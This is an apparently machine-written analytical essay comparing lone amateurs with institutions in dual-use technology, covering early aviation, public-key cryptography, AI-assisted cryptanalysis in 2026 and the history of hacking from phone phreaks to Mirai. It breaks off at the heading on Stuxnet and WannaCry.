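# Lone Amateurs Against Institutions in Dual-Use Technology: The Historical Record and What It Suggests for Frontier AI

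## What would count as an amateur outpacing an institution

Dual-use technology serves peaceful ends but can also serve military, criminal or other harmful ones. Examples include aircraft, ciphers, rockets, laboratory biology and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and universities do most of the costly work in these fields, but there are also stories of people with little money and no official position who succeeded before them. People who hope for, or worry about, powerful AI from outside the large laboratories often cite these stories. Whether the stories support the hope or the worry depends a good deal on who counts as an amateur, what counts as success, and what counts as achieving it first. The invention of the aeroplane, one of the best-known cases, shows how difficult these questions are to settle.

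### The Wrights and Langley

In 1903 two American teams were trying to build a powered airplane that could carry a person. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, led one, and Wilbur and Orville Wright, brothers who built and repaired bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, led the other.

Langley had public money and a long head start. The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification asked him for a man-carrying machine in 1898, according to *Manned Flight Attempts*, and the War Department gave him $50,000, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History but Didn’t Have the Right Stuff*. *Rebuilding a Reputation* puts his spending at $73,000, including money he borrowed from the Smithsonian's internal funds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* reports that he had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years, flown large powered models and overseen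 the building of an engine of more than 50 horsepower. His full-size machine, the Great Aerodrome, failed in its first trial, from a houseboat on the Potomac in October 1903. On the second try, in December, it flipped onto its back and fell into the river, and the pilot, Charles Manly, barely survived.

The Wrights' bicycle business paid for their experiments and left them time to do them, according to *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina* (East, 1961), a National Park Service handbook. Their father had given each of his children $1,000, but the brothers put theirs into stock and never used it for their aviation work. Orville later recalled spending less than $1,000 in cash, including train fares. In *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, Kelly estimated that the total would have stayed under $2,000 even if the brothers had charged for their own labour. *Winning Without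 Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) repeats the biographer David McCullough's comparison, in which Langley spent 70 times as much as the Wrights. Counting only the War Department's money and using Kelly's higher figure for the Wrights, Langley still spent about 25 times as much.

Nine days after Langley's last failure, the brothers made four flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds and the last 852 feet in 59 seconds. By October 1905 they could stay up for 38 minutes and cover 24 miles.

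The Wrights' cheap project won because the main thing everyone lacked in 1903 was an understanding of flight, and a bicycle shop could afford the experiments that supplied it. Langley had built his full-size machine by scaling up his models, but the loads on a frame grow much faster than the frame does. The Wrights treated control as a problem in its own right. In 1899 they tested their idea of twisting the wingtips to restore balance on a kite with a five-foot wingspan. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel. Their mechanic, Charles Taylor, describes it in Taylor and Hall (1948), *Interview with Charles E. Taylor*, as a box with a fan at one end, and says he ground its measuring balances from old hacksaw blades. They also found no usable theory of the air propeller, so they worked one out. East credits the resulting propeller with turning about two thirds of the engine's power into useful work,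 a third more than Langley had managed.

The United States Army turned down the brothers' first offers without looking into them, signed a contract in February 1908 and accepted its first aeroplane in August 1909. The owners of a bicycle shop therefore had an aeroplane more than five years before their own army did. The lead did not last, and by 1912, according to a survey from the U.S. Naval Institute, engineers with laboratories had replaced "the crude efforts of the pioneer inventors". The New York Times' *America Beaten by All, Says Expert* (1912) attributed some of the survey's words to Captain Washington Chambers, the chief of the navy's aviation corps. The survey put French spending on military aviation at $7.4 million, about $1 million of it from public subscription, and American spending at $140,000. Italy already had 40 aeroplanes at war in North Africa, where their pilots had tried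 dropping bombs. Germany had founded an aerodynamics laboratory at Göttingen as one of the first steps towards a large air fleet.

The National Park Service's *Dayton, Aviation, and the First World War* counts 260 French military aeroplanes and six American ones at the outbreak of war in 1914. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *World War I Begins* gives France 136 and the United States fewer than a dozen. Such counts are rough, but on either one a private person could not have competed. An aeroplane by then often cost between $5,000 and $10,000. The National Park Service also blames the long patent fight between the Wrights and the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss for holding American aviation back, so the inventors' early lead may have contributed to their country's lag.

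### Four terms

The claim that the Wrights were amateurs who outpaced an institution has four terms, and nearly all of them fit the brothers imperfectly, though most people would readily accept the claim.

*Dual-use technology* is the easiest term to apply. The aeroplane qualifies because the Army wanted a flying machine for war before one existed, and Italy used aeroplanes in war within eight years of Kitty Hawk. But a technology can be dual-use even if an early version has no military use. The machine of December 1903 flew for under a minute, close to the ground, and would have been useless to an army. A claim that an amateur outpaced an institution therefore has to name the capability. The Wrights achieved controlled powered flight, but they never had an air force, which is a separate capability.

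An *institution* is a state agency, company, university or other body that pays staff and owns equipment for the work. The Smithsonian and the War Department qualify. The Wright Cycle Company falls narrowly outside the definition because the brothers hired Taylor, in June 1901 at $18 a week, to look after the bicycles, although he later built the aeroplane's engine there in six weeks with a lathe and a drill press. The aeroplane company they formed in 1909 clearly qualifies. Taylor, who described it as "beginning to be big business", had men under him in its engine shop.

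A *lone amateur* is one person working outside any employer's or state's programme, without its money, equipment or secrets. The term implies nothing about skill; the Wrights were very good mechanics. Whether they had worked alone was a sensitive question even then. In a press statement of January 1904, Wright and Wright, in *Orville and Wilbur Wright's story, in their own words*, said that they had worked at their own expense "without assistance from any individual or institution". Octave Chanute, an engineer who had advised and encouraged them for years, wrote to ask what they had meant by this about him (Chanute (1904), *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*). Wilbur replied that the brothers had "paid the freight" and wanted to make clear that, unlike Langley, they could keep their discoveries to themselves (Wright (1904), *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*).

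That is a fair answer about money, but a less convincing one about help in general. The Smithsonian had sent Wilbur a reading list in 1899 that included Langley's own work. The brothers chose Kitty Hawk after studying Weather Bureau records, and men from the nearby life-saving station helped haul the machine up the hill for its first trial. None of this amounts to an institution's money or secrets, since anyone could have written to the Smithsonian. The brothers therefore still count as amateurs, but not as lone ones, because there were two of them and they had a mechanic.

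People use "lone" for at least five arrangements, which lean on institutions to very different degrees:

- One unpaid person, with their own money and tools. This is the strict sense, and "lone amateur" without further comment means this.
- A small unpaid team. The Wrights belong here, if one forgives them Taylor's wages.
- A volunteer network, in which many people who may never meet each give some hours to a common project. Nobody draws a salary for it, but the labour can add up to more than a company could hire.
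- A paid professional working alone, such as a professor who takes up a problem that nobody assigned. The salary buys the time, and an institution usually supplied the training.
- One employee using an institution's resources. Langley himself comes close to this. Had the Great Aerodrome flown, it would have been easy to tell the story of one stubborn man and his dream, and to leave out the War Department.

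### Five outcomes

The fourth term, *outpace*, means to reach a capability before any institution has it. Popular accounts tend to confuse this with four other results, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a retired piano tuner, working in her garage on her savings, builds an underwater microphone that can detect a submarine 50 kilometres away.

If no navy, company or university can hear one beyond 20 kilometres that year, she is first. She has outpaced all of them.

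Suppose instead that a navy laboratory built the same device six years earlier and kept it secret. She publishes her design, the newspapers credit her, and the navy's earlier work comes to light only when somebody opens the archive. She was the first to publish, her work is still original, and everyone outside the navy got the microphone sooner because of her, but she did not outpace the navy. On the day she publishes, nobody outside the laboratory can tell this case from the previous one, so a claim to have been first is provisional in any field where states keep secrets.

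An amateur *matches* an institution when she has the same capability as the best institution at the same time. For example, she matches the navy if its engineers reach 50 kilometres in the same spring as she does, with neither side aware of the other.

She might also reach the same range years after the navy. If the navy reached 50 kilometres eight years ago and she does so now because the parts have become cheap, she has matched it after a *lag* of eight years. The lag is the time between an institution first having a capability and an outsider having it. The navy may well hear submarines at 200 kilometres by now, in which case she has matched only its earlier capability and is still far behind.

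Last, a *narrow win* is beating an institution at one task, such as finding one flaw, without matching its overall capability. While listening to recordings, the piano tuner notices that a pump in one class of submarine hums at a constant pitch, which the navy's analysts had missed. She can now pick out that class with a cheap microphone, but only the navy can hear other submarines. Her discovery may still endanger the crews of that class.

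### How the wording decides the answer

Whether the Wright brothers count as amateurs who outpaced an institution depends on the definition. If it only requires outsiders with little money to beat a state-funded programme to a technology of great military importance, they are an excellent example. If it requires one person, without a payroll, to acquire a militarily useful capability before any institution did, their 1903 flight does not qualify, because there were two inventors, they paid a mechanic, and their machine could not yet have been used for scouting.

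Whether an amateur outpaced an institution can depend on how the achievement is defined. In 1914 the Smithsonian hired Curtiss, whom a federal court had just found to be infringing the Wrights' patent, to try to fly Langley's machine. Abbot, in *The 1914 Tests Of The Langley "Aerodrome"*, prints Orville's long list of the rebuilders' changes, including different wing bracing, new controls and propellers reshaped after early Wright blades. With Langley's engine the machine left the water several times, for about five seconds at most. The museum still exhibited it under a label that called it the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight". The label credited the machine with being able to fly, without claiming that Langley had flown it in 1903, and by that standard the institution had beaten the amateurs. Orville sent the original Wright machine to a museum in London. Abbot,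 who became the Smithsonian's secretary in 1928, had the label changed that year, and in 1942 he conceded that the tests had not warranted the Institution's statements.

The right definition depends on its purpose. Someone who fears that a dangerous capability will spread should care about how long amateurs lag behind institutions, since a weapon does harm in the hands of its second owner too. A defender with one weak point has to worry about narrow wins. But only cases in which an amateur outpaced an institution, or at least matched it at the same time, directly support the claim that a person in a garage could build the best AI in the world. Examples of volunteer networks and narrow wins may still be instructive, provided they are labeled as such.

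The first question is how often lone amateurs, or looser sorts of outsider, have matched or outpaced institutions in dual-use technology, and under what conditions. The Wrights alone cannot settle this, because a list of remembered winners suffers from selection bias and tends to omit people like Percy Pilcher, an English experimenter who died in a glider crash, and Hiram Maxim, who spent $100,000 on a flying machine and gave up. The second question is whether those conditions hold for AI. The Wrights had published literature to start from and a problem they could solve with cheap experiments. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given date, costs far more to train than a bicycle shop could ever have earned. But the conditions for obtaining a model that somebody else has built may be much easier to meet than those for building one.

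## Cryptography: being first and being first in public

Cryptography, the making and breaking of secret codes, ought to suit outsiders because much of the work is mathematics and needs little equipment. But the best-funded institutions keep their results secret, and cases very like the invented one of the piano tuner and the navy laboratory have happened at least twice.

### How strangers can share a secret

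Most ciphers scramble a message with a key, a secret number that the sender and the recipient both hold. Until the 1970s, somebody had to deliver that key before two people could exchange encrypted messages, which is inconvenient for an army and nearly impossible for millions of strangers. Public-key cryptography removes this step by giving each person two linked keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it.

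A closely related method, the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, lets two people agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. Suppose Ann and Ben agree openly on the numbers 3 and 17. After every calculation, they divide the result by 17 and keep only the remainder.

1. Ann secretly picks 6. She multiplies six 3s together, which gives 729, and sends Ben the remainder, 15.
2. Ben secretly picks 7. He multiplies seven 3s together, which gives 2,187, and sends Ann the remainder, 11.
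3. Ann raises Ben's 11 to the power of 6. She gets 1,771,561, and the remainder is 8.
4. Ben raises Ann's 15 to the power of 7. He gets 170,859,375, and the remainder is also 8.

Ann and Ben both get 8 because each has, in effect, multiplied forty-two 3s together. The eavesdropper has heard 3, 17, 15 and 11, but needs Ann's 6 or Ben's 7 to find the 8. With numbers this small, sixteen guesses would be enough to find either secret number. If Ann and Ben replace 17 with a suitable number hundreds of digits long, their computers still finish in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover the secret numbers in any practical time.

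Some public-key methods also work in reverse. The owner uses the private key to make a digital signature, a number that anyone can check with the public key and that only the owner could have produced.

### GCHQ and the outsiders

As far as anyone outside the secret agencies knows, the idea of public-key encryption first came to James Ellis, who worked in the code-making arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The armed forces were struggling to manage vast quantities of keys, and everyone assumed that secret communication needed them. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis writes that a wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. It described a phone system in which the listener added noise to the line and then subtracted it, so that an interceptor heard only noise even though the two speakers had shared no secret. In bed one night, Ellis worked out that ordinary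 encryption could do the same. The proof took him a few minutes, but it relied on look-up tables far too large to build.

Clifford Cocks, who had just arrived at GCHQ with a mathematics degree from Cambridge, supplied a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out the product. Anyone can encrypt with the product, but decrypting requires the primes. This is a special case of RSA, the algorithm that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in 1977. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, wrote up a scheme based on powers and remainders in January 1974, and later thought of the simpler exchange that Ann and Ben used.

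Three Americans who had seen none of these papers reached the same ideas, and they relied on institutions to different degrees. In 1974, as a student at Berkeley, Ralph Merkle proposed a course project on sharing a key over an open line. His teacher was unimpressed, so Merkle dropped the course and kept working on the idea. In his scheme, Ann sends Ben a million puzzles, each containing a different key and label. Ben solves one at random and tells Ann its label. An eavesdropper cannot tell which puzzle has that label without solving about half a million of them. Merkle had a university education but no pay, supervisor or assignment for this work, so he comes closest of the three to being a lone amateur.

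Whitfield Diffie left a job at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and travelled the United States on his savings, looking for people who would talk to him about cryptography. In 1974 he met Martin Hellman, a professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, who later found him paid research work there. Diffie started out almost alone but had university support by the time he and Hellman published. Hellman was a paid professional throughout, though nobody had assigned him the problem.

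| Step | Inside GCHQ | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| RSA or a close variant | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Key exchange using powers | Williamson, related scheme January 1974, the exchange itself August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Digital signatures | None known | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

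On these dates, the outsiders were about six years behind GCHQ on the general idea and three and a half years behind on RSA. Williamson's paper on key exchange came only three months before Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* appeared in print, though Ellis says Williamson thought of the idea well before he wrote it up.

The outsiders saw things that GCHQ had missed. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Armies pass keys down a chain of command, and soldiers rarely need to write to strangers. Schneier went too far in saying that the British did not see their invention as an answer to key management, since Ellis had started from that problem. But Ellis had started from the armed forces' version of it, and the public's version was much bigger. GCHQ also missed digital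 signatures. Ellis remarked that RSA uses the same process for encrypting and decrypting, which is what makes RSA signatures possible, but the benefit he mentioned was simpler equipment.

Secrecy was partly to blame, because it limited whom Williamson could ask for help. In *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Campbell quotes him telling his colleagues that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. An academic could have asked anyone in the world. Once the ideas were public, others used them quickly. By 1986, according to Campbell, American engineers had put RSA into sealed monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site to help verify arms control. Their leading designer had learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American*.

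### How anyone can tell who was first

GCHQ made its claim in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Until then the public could not judge it, and even Diffie could get no answer. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from a centre run by the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, describes one attempt in a Cheltenham pub in about 1982. When Diffie asked Ellis how he had invented the method, Ellis replied, "That is what you did."

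Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained to Campbell that historians could not check the dates of the papers GCHQ then released, because the agency had put only retyped versions on its website and would not supply copies of the originals. Bomgardner's history has since provided better support for GCHQ's account, citing an internal NSA memorandum of October 1976 that mentions Williamson's top secret paper of 1974. The NSA was GCHQ's close partner and hardly neutral, but its staff had no obvious reason to invent a British paper in a secret memorandum. Diffie also accepted the British claim. The NSA's own claim to have discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s is much weaker. Its director, Bobby Inman, made the claim in a speech, and nobody had substantiated it by 1999, when Campbell was writing.

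A second case concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed with advice from the NSA and that the American government adopted in 1977. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published a new way of attacking such ciphers, which they called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. If some changes appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

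Differential cryptanalysis worked very well against several other ciphers but poorly against DES. The best version of the attack on DES needed 2^47 chosen messages, about 140 trillion, though small changes to the tables inside DES made the cipher far easier to break. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why. His team had known about the method by 1974, about 16 years before academic researchers published it, and had built DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design principles secret, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

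In this case, unlike GCHQ's, outsiders could have suspected the truth before anyone disclosed it, because the secret knowledge had visibly affected a public product, which is unusual. Agencies also choose which old secrets to release, and they have more reason to publicise a race they won than one they lost, so the two known cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often agencies were first. When an outsider appears to have been first in cryptography, the safest description is "first in public".

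### Pretty Good Privacy

Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer and peace campaigner in Boulder, Colorado, came much closer than Diffie or Hellman to working alone with his own money. In early 1991 the US Senate was considering a bill with a clause that called on communications companies to ensure the government could read people's messages. Zimmermann rushed to finish an encryption program for ordinary computers before the bill could pass. He later said he missed five mortgage payments while writing it. In June he gave the program away as Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP.

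Zimmermann wrote PGP and designed how people used it, but many of its ideas were not his. It used RSA for public-key encryption. Charlie Merritt, a programmer who had already made RSA run on small computers, taught him how to do arithmetic with very large numbers. RSA is slow, so PGP encrypted each message with a faster conventional cipher and a new random key, then used RSA to encrypt only that key.

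Zimmermann used a conventional cipher of his own, Bass-O-Matic, named after a television sketch about putting a fish in a blender. At a cryptography conference that summer, Biham pointed out serious weaknesses in it. PGP 2.0, released in September 1992, replaced it with IDEA, a cipher that Xuejia Lai and James Massey had designed at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich (ETH Zurich).

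Zimmermann was open about this kind of mistake. He recalled in the PGP manual that in college he had invented a cipher he thought was brilliant, and that years later he found it in textbooks as a simple exercise for students of codebreaking.

The designer of a home-made cipher gets little warning if it is weak, because its output looks just as scrambled as a strong cipher's. The Wrights could see when a glider failed to turn, but a cipher designer depends on skilled people trying to break the cipher. Zimmermann got expert criticism for free because cryptography by then had an open research community, which had barely existed when Diffie was driving around looking for people to talk to.

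PGP spread because people could copy it for free. Friends of Zimmermann posted it on electronic bulletin boards and the internet, and it soon left the United States. Volunteers in several countries helped write version 2.0 and released it from the Netherlands and New Zealand, where American export law did not apply.

The United States then classed strong encryption software as a munition, and in 1993 the Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported PGP illegally. He was also in dispute with the company that controlled the RSA patent, until MIT released a licensed version in 1994. The next year MIT's press printed the entire source code as a book, because the export rules on software did not cover printed books. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging him, and he founded a company to sell PGP.

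Governments had strong encryption long before 1991, and companies were already selling products that used RSA, so Zimmermann did not outpace any institution. He made strong encryption available to everyone else sooner. An activist with a cheap computer could now protect a message with a cipher that no government was known to be able to break, though an intruder might still read the message on her computer before she encrypted it.

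### A machine for breaking DES

In 1998 a small organisation did something similar for codebreaking, and the arithmetic shows why it was possible. A DES key is a string of 56 binary digits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. The simplest attack, brute force, tries them all, which would take a computer testing a million keys a second about 2,300 years. But in 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million special chips could do it in about a day.

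The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a slower version in under a year for less than $250,000. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the group, led the project. Paul Kocher's company, Cryptography Research, designed the machine with Advanced Wireless Technologies, which built it. Its more than 1,800 custom chips could together test about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying all 2^56 keys would take a little over nine days, and finding the right one would take half that time on average. In July 1998 the machine solved a public challenge in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of the keys.

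The foundation paid staff and hired companies, so this was a small institution beating a standard that a much larger one had promoted. Outsiders also cannot know whether the NSA had built such a machine earlier. The win was very narrow, because each extra binary digit in a key doubles the work, and IDEA, the cipher in PGP, had a 128-bit key. At the same speed, trying every IDEA key would take about 10^20 years, many times the age of the universe.

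### One researcher with a restricted model

The DES machine needed only chips, not new insight into the cipher. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that required some insight, most of which came from its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview.

The first was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University (2026) describes its designers as an international team that included Léo Ducas, a professor there. In May NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) had listed it as a contender for a future American standard. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the successor to the agency that adopted DES.)

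HAWK relies on the geometry of lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key gives the lengths of a set of arrows and the angles between them, while the private key gives the arrows themselves. Finding the arrows from the public key is very hard. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis show how to use a symmetry of HAWK's number system to build a smaller lattice from the public key. The shortest arrows in this lattice can be used to recover the private key. For HAWK-512, a version proposed for real use, the attack cuts the estimated work from 2^150 basic computing steps to at most 2^108, which is still far too many to carry out. But it broke the smaller HAWK-256 within a few hours on one server, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the contest the day after publication, after confirming the result,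 according to The Hacker News (2026).

The second attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds, and the new attack works on seven but does not affect full AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the improvement over the best earlier attack at 200 to 800 times. But the attacker still has to get 2^105 chosen messages encrypted. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), if this data is counted too, the improvement shrinks to a factor of about 6.5 (2.7 bits).

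| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | About 60 hours, including checks | About a week |
| Model use, at the prices customers pay | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| What people did | One researcher gave occasional advice on organising the work and choosing software | One researcher built the software around the model and sent a few short prompts |
| Checking | Run the code and see whether it recovers a key | Two researchers, nearly a month |

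The researcher on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The AES prompts were mostly encouragement. Claude reported at the end of its first runs that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher, and the researcher kept telling it to look for something new and hard.

Most of the ingredients of the HAWK attack had already been published. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought this made the result more worrying, because it suggested that thorough use of well-known tools could break a serious candidate. He also saw checking results as the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look right than at producing correct ones.

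In this report's terms, each project was the work of an institution, even though a single researcher steered the model for a matter of days. The researchers had Anthropic's salaries, its computers and a model that outsiders could not use, and the $100,000 does not include the cost of training that model. Their position was much like that of Langley, who had the War Department's money. Whether to credit an individual or an institution is also a question for RSA-896, a 270-digit number set as a public challenge. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, calls it a number "I factored with Claude". Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher who could also use idle graphics processors.

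The comparison with Langley is incomplete, though, because his money paid for years of skilled work, and anyone else with the same sum would still have needed the skill. Someone with Mythos Preview and $100,000, less than half the price of the DES machine, might have broken HAWK without being an expert on lattices. The obstacle was access to the model and the money, and Green, a professional cryptographer, remarked that he had neither.

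People without that access were already achieving narrow successes. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, an academic at Tampere University in Finland, used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to test another team's proposed attack on HAWK. Saarinen (2026) recounts in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that after two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts, the experiments pointed to a faulty assumption in the attack. His AI experiments also led to a method that solved old challenge problems for a different kind of cipher, one of them in about six minutes on a laptop, though the method works only for particular settings.

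José Luis Delgado, who lists himself as an independent researcher, comes closer to the strict sense of a lone amateur. In *Full-Key Recovery and Forgery from One MQOM v2.1 Signature*, Delgado (2026) attacks another of NIST's nine candidates. The attack takes 2^142.3 steps, about a third fewer than NIST's benchmark of 2^143. That is still too many for anyone ever to run, but it puts the scheme below its target security level.

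The choice of model still makes a large difference. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test that includes deliberately weakened ciphers, Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke at least one version of 61 schemes, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run.

Restricted models also make it hard again to say who was first. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it on 28 July. On 17 July, an anonymous preprint described a weaker attack that used a different route. Hengyi Luo later claimed the preprint and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced it with little human guidance. Luo published first, although Anthropic had privately found an attack earlier, much as in 1976, except that the gap was only weeks.

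In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two current standards, and published it two weeks later. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes a weekend of speculation that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, says that the announcement of a panel of experts to assess such findings made the rumours worse. The panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack was vastly slower against the actual standards than existing attacks, which were already impractical. Outsiders learned this within weeks because Anthropic chose to publish, whereas GCHQ had made them wait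 27 years.

Saarinen compares closed American models to the government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and calls for powerful open ones. The comparison is fair regarding motive, but a restricted model is much easier to control than PGP was. Zimmermann's program fitted on a floppy disk, and nobody could take back a copy once it had left the country. A cryptographer who rents a model never has a copy, and the company can end the access at any time.

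## Early hacking and after: finding one flaw and controlling the effect

Intruders rarely need to break a strong cipher, because the computers holding the messages usually have weaknesses that are easier to exploit. Teenagers and students have found such weaknesses for decades, sometimes in the systems of armies and very large companies. Their break-ins are good evidence that one person can beat an institution at something, but breaking into a computer is often less of an achievement than it seems.

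### Three different capabilities

A defender has to close every flaw because an intruder needs to find only one. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's latest yearly review of attacks on previously unknown flaws, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) write that a breach takes "only a single point of failure".

Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, each with a 0.5% chance of having a flaw that a stranger could use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all 1,000 computers are safe is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. Halving the risk on every machine would be difficult, and would raise that chance to only about 8%. Real flaws are not independent, since the same bad setting often appears on hundreds of machines, but a large network is still hard to keep free of flaws.

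Staying undetected after breaking in is a separate capability, though, and here the odds favor the defender, who needs only one alarm to go off. If each of 100 actions inside the network has a 3% chance of raising an alarm, the intruder has less than a 5% chance of finishing unnoticed.

A third capability is producing a chosen effect on a chosen target. A thief who will take a television from any unlocked house needs no particular knowledge of the house, but someone who wants to stop one machine in one factory has to get into that factory, however good its locks are, and understand the machine.

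### From telephone whistles to Mirai

In the 1960s and 1970s, scattered American hobbyists known as phone phreaks learned to control parts of AT&T's long-distance telephone network. AT&T sent its control signals down the same line as the callers' voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz meant a line was free, so a caller who produced that tone could seize the line and dial onwards without paying. Joe Engressia, who was blind and had perfect pitch, could whistle the tone. Others used a toy whistle from a cereal box or built a tone generator, called a blue box, from cheap parts. AT&T's technical journal had published the frequencies.

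The phreaks could get into AT&T's network and make free calls, which was a clear but narrow win over one of the largest companies in the world. They were worse at avoiding detection. From 1964 AT&T secretly scanned millions of calls for stray tones, and it eventually removed the flaw by moving its control signals to a separate channel.

The 414s were a small group of teenagers and young men from Milwaukee, named after the local telephone area code. In 1983 they used home computers and modems to enter dozens of systems, including an unclassified computer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and one at the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York. The passwords were easy to guess, and many owners had never changed the ones that came with the machines. At the cancer centre the group deleted some billing records, at a cost of about $1,500, and an administrator noticed the intrusion.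 The members had mostly been looking around, and the FBI soon identified them.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, did far more damage in November 1988 without intending any. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and released it onto the internet from a machine at MIT. It broke into computers by exploiting several flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. Morris wanted it to spread widely without being noticed, so each copy checked whether the computer already had one. He feared that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report that they had a copy, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven.

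One in seven turned out to be far too often, and copies piled up until the computers could do nothing but run them. A friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was too clogged for it to reach many people in time. The usual estimate, which began as a rough guess, is that the worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. An appeals court later put the cost per site at between $200 and more than $53,000.

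Morris had a university's training and computers, so he is not a strict example of a lone amateur. He showed that one person could get into thousands of systems in a night. But he failed to stay unseen, and he caused an effect he had tried to prevent.

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders entered unclassified Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. Within weeks, investigators traced it to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had coached them. They had used a flaw in the Solaris operating system for which a patch had been available for months. The investigation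 was named Solar Sunrise, after Solaris.

The three got into military computers and planted programs to collect passwords, but they did not stay hidden for long and never disrupted a military operation. Officials had inferred from the targets and the timing that a state was responsible, although the intrusions took only fairly ordinary skill. In the same year, American investigators began to uncover Moonlight Maze, a much quieter set of intrusions that they traced to Russia. Those intruders had been inside government and university networks since at least 1996.

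In 2016, three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, built Mirai, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked devices that one operator can direct. Their program looked for internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had one of about 60 factory passwords. Mirai and its imitators controlled some 600,000 devices at their peak. An operator could use them to flood a website with traffic until it failed. The three began with the market for Minecraft game servers, where knocking a rival offline brings in customers.

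An attacker who knocks a particular website offline has chosen both the target and the effect, though the effect is crude. In September 2016 a Mirai attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website reached about 620 gigabits per second, nearly twice the largest attack that the company protecting the site had seen before. For a while, three people could launch attacks that few institutions could resist.

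Mirai's creators lost control of it at the end of September, when Jha published the code, apparently to make it harder to link to him. In October other people used a Mirai botnet to attack Sony's PlayStation network, and the attack overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became unreachable for hours across much of the United States. In November a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, tried to add the home routers of Deutsche Telekom's customers to his botnet. The routers crashed instead, and about 900,000 customers lost their connections.

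Much of the worst damage from Morris's worm and from Mirai was accidental, so the size of the damage is a poor measure of the author's skill. Accidents are still a risk, but a person who can cause a large disruption may be unable to cause the particular one they want.

### Stuxnet and WannaCry

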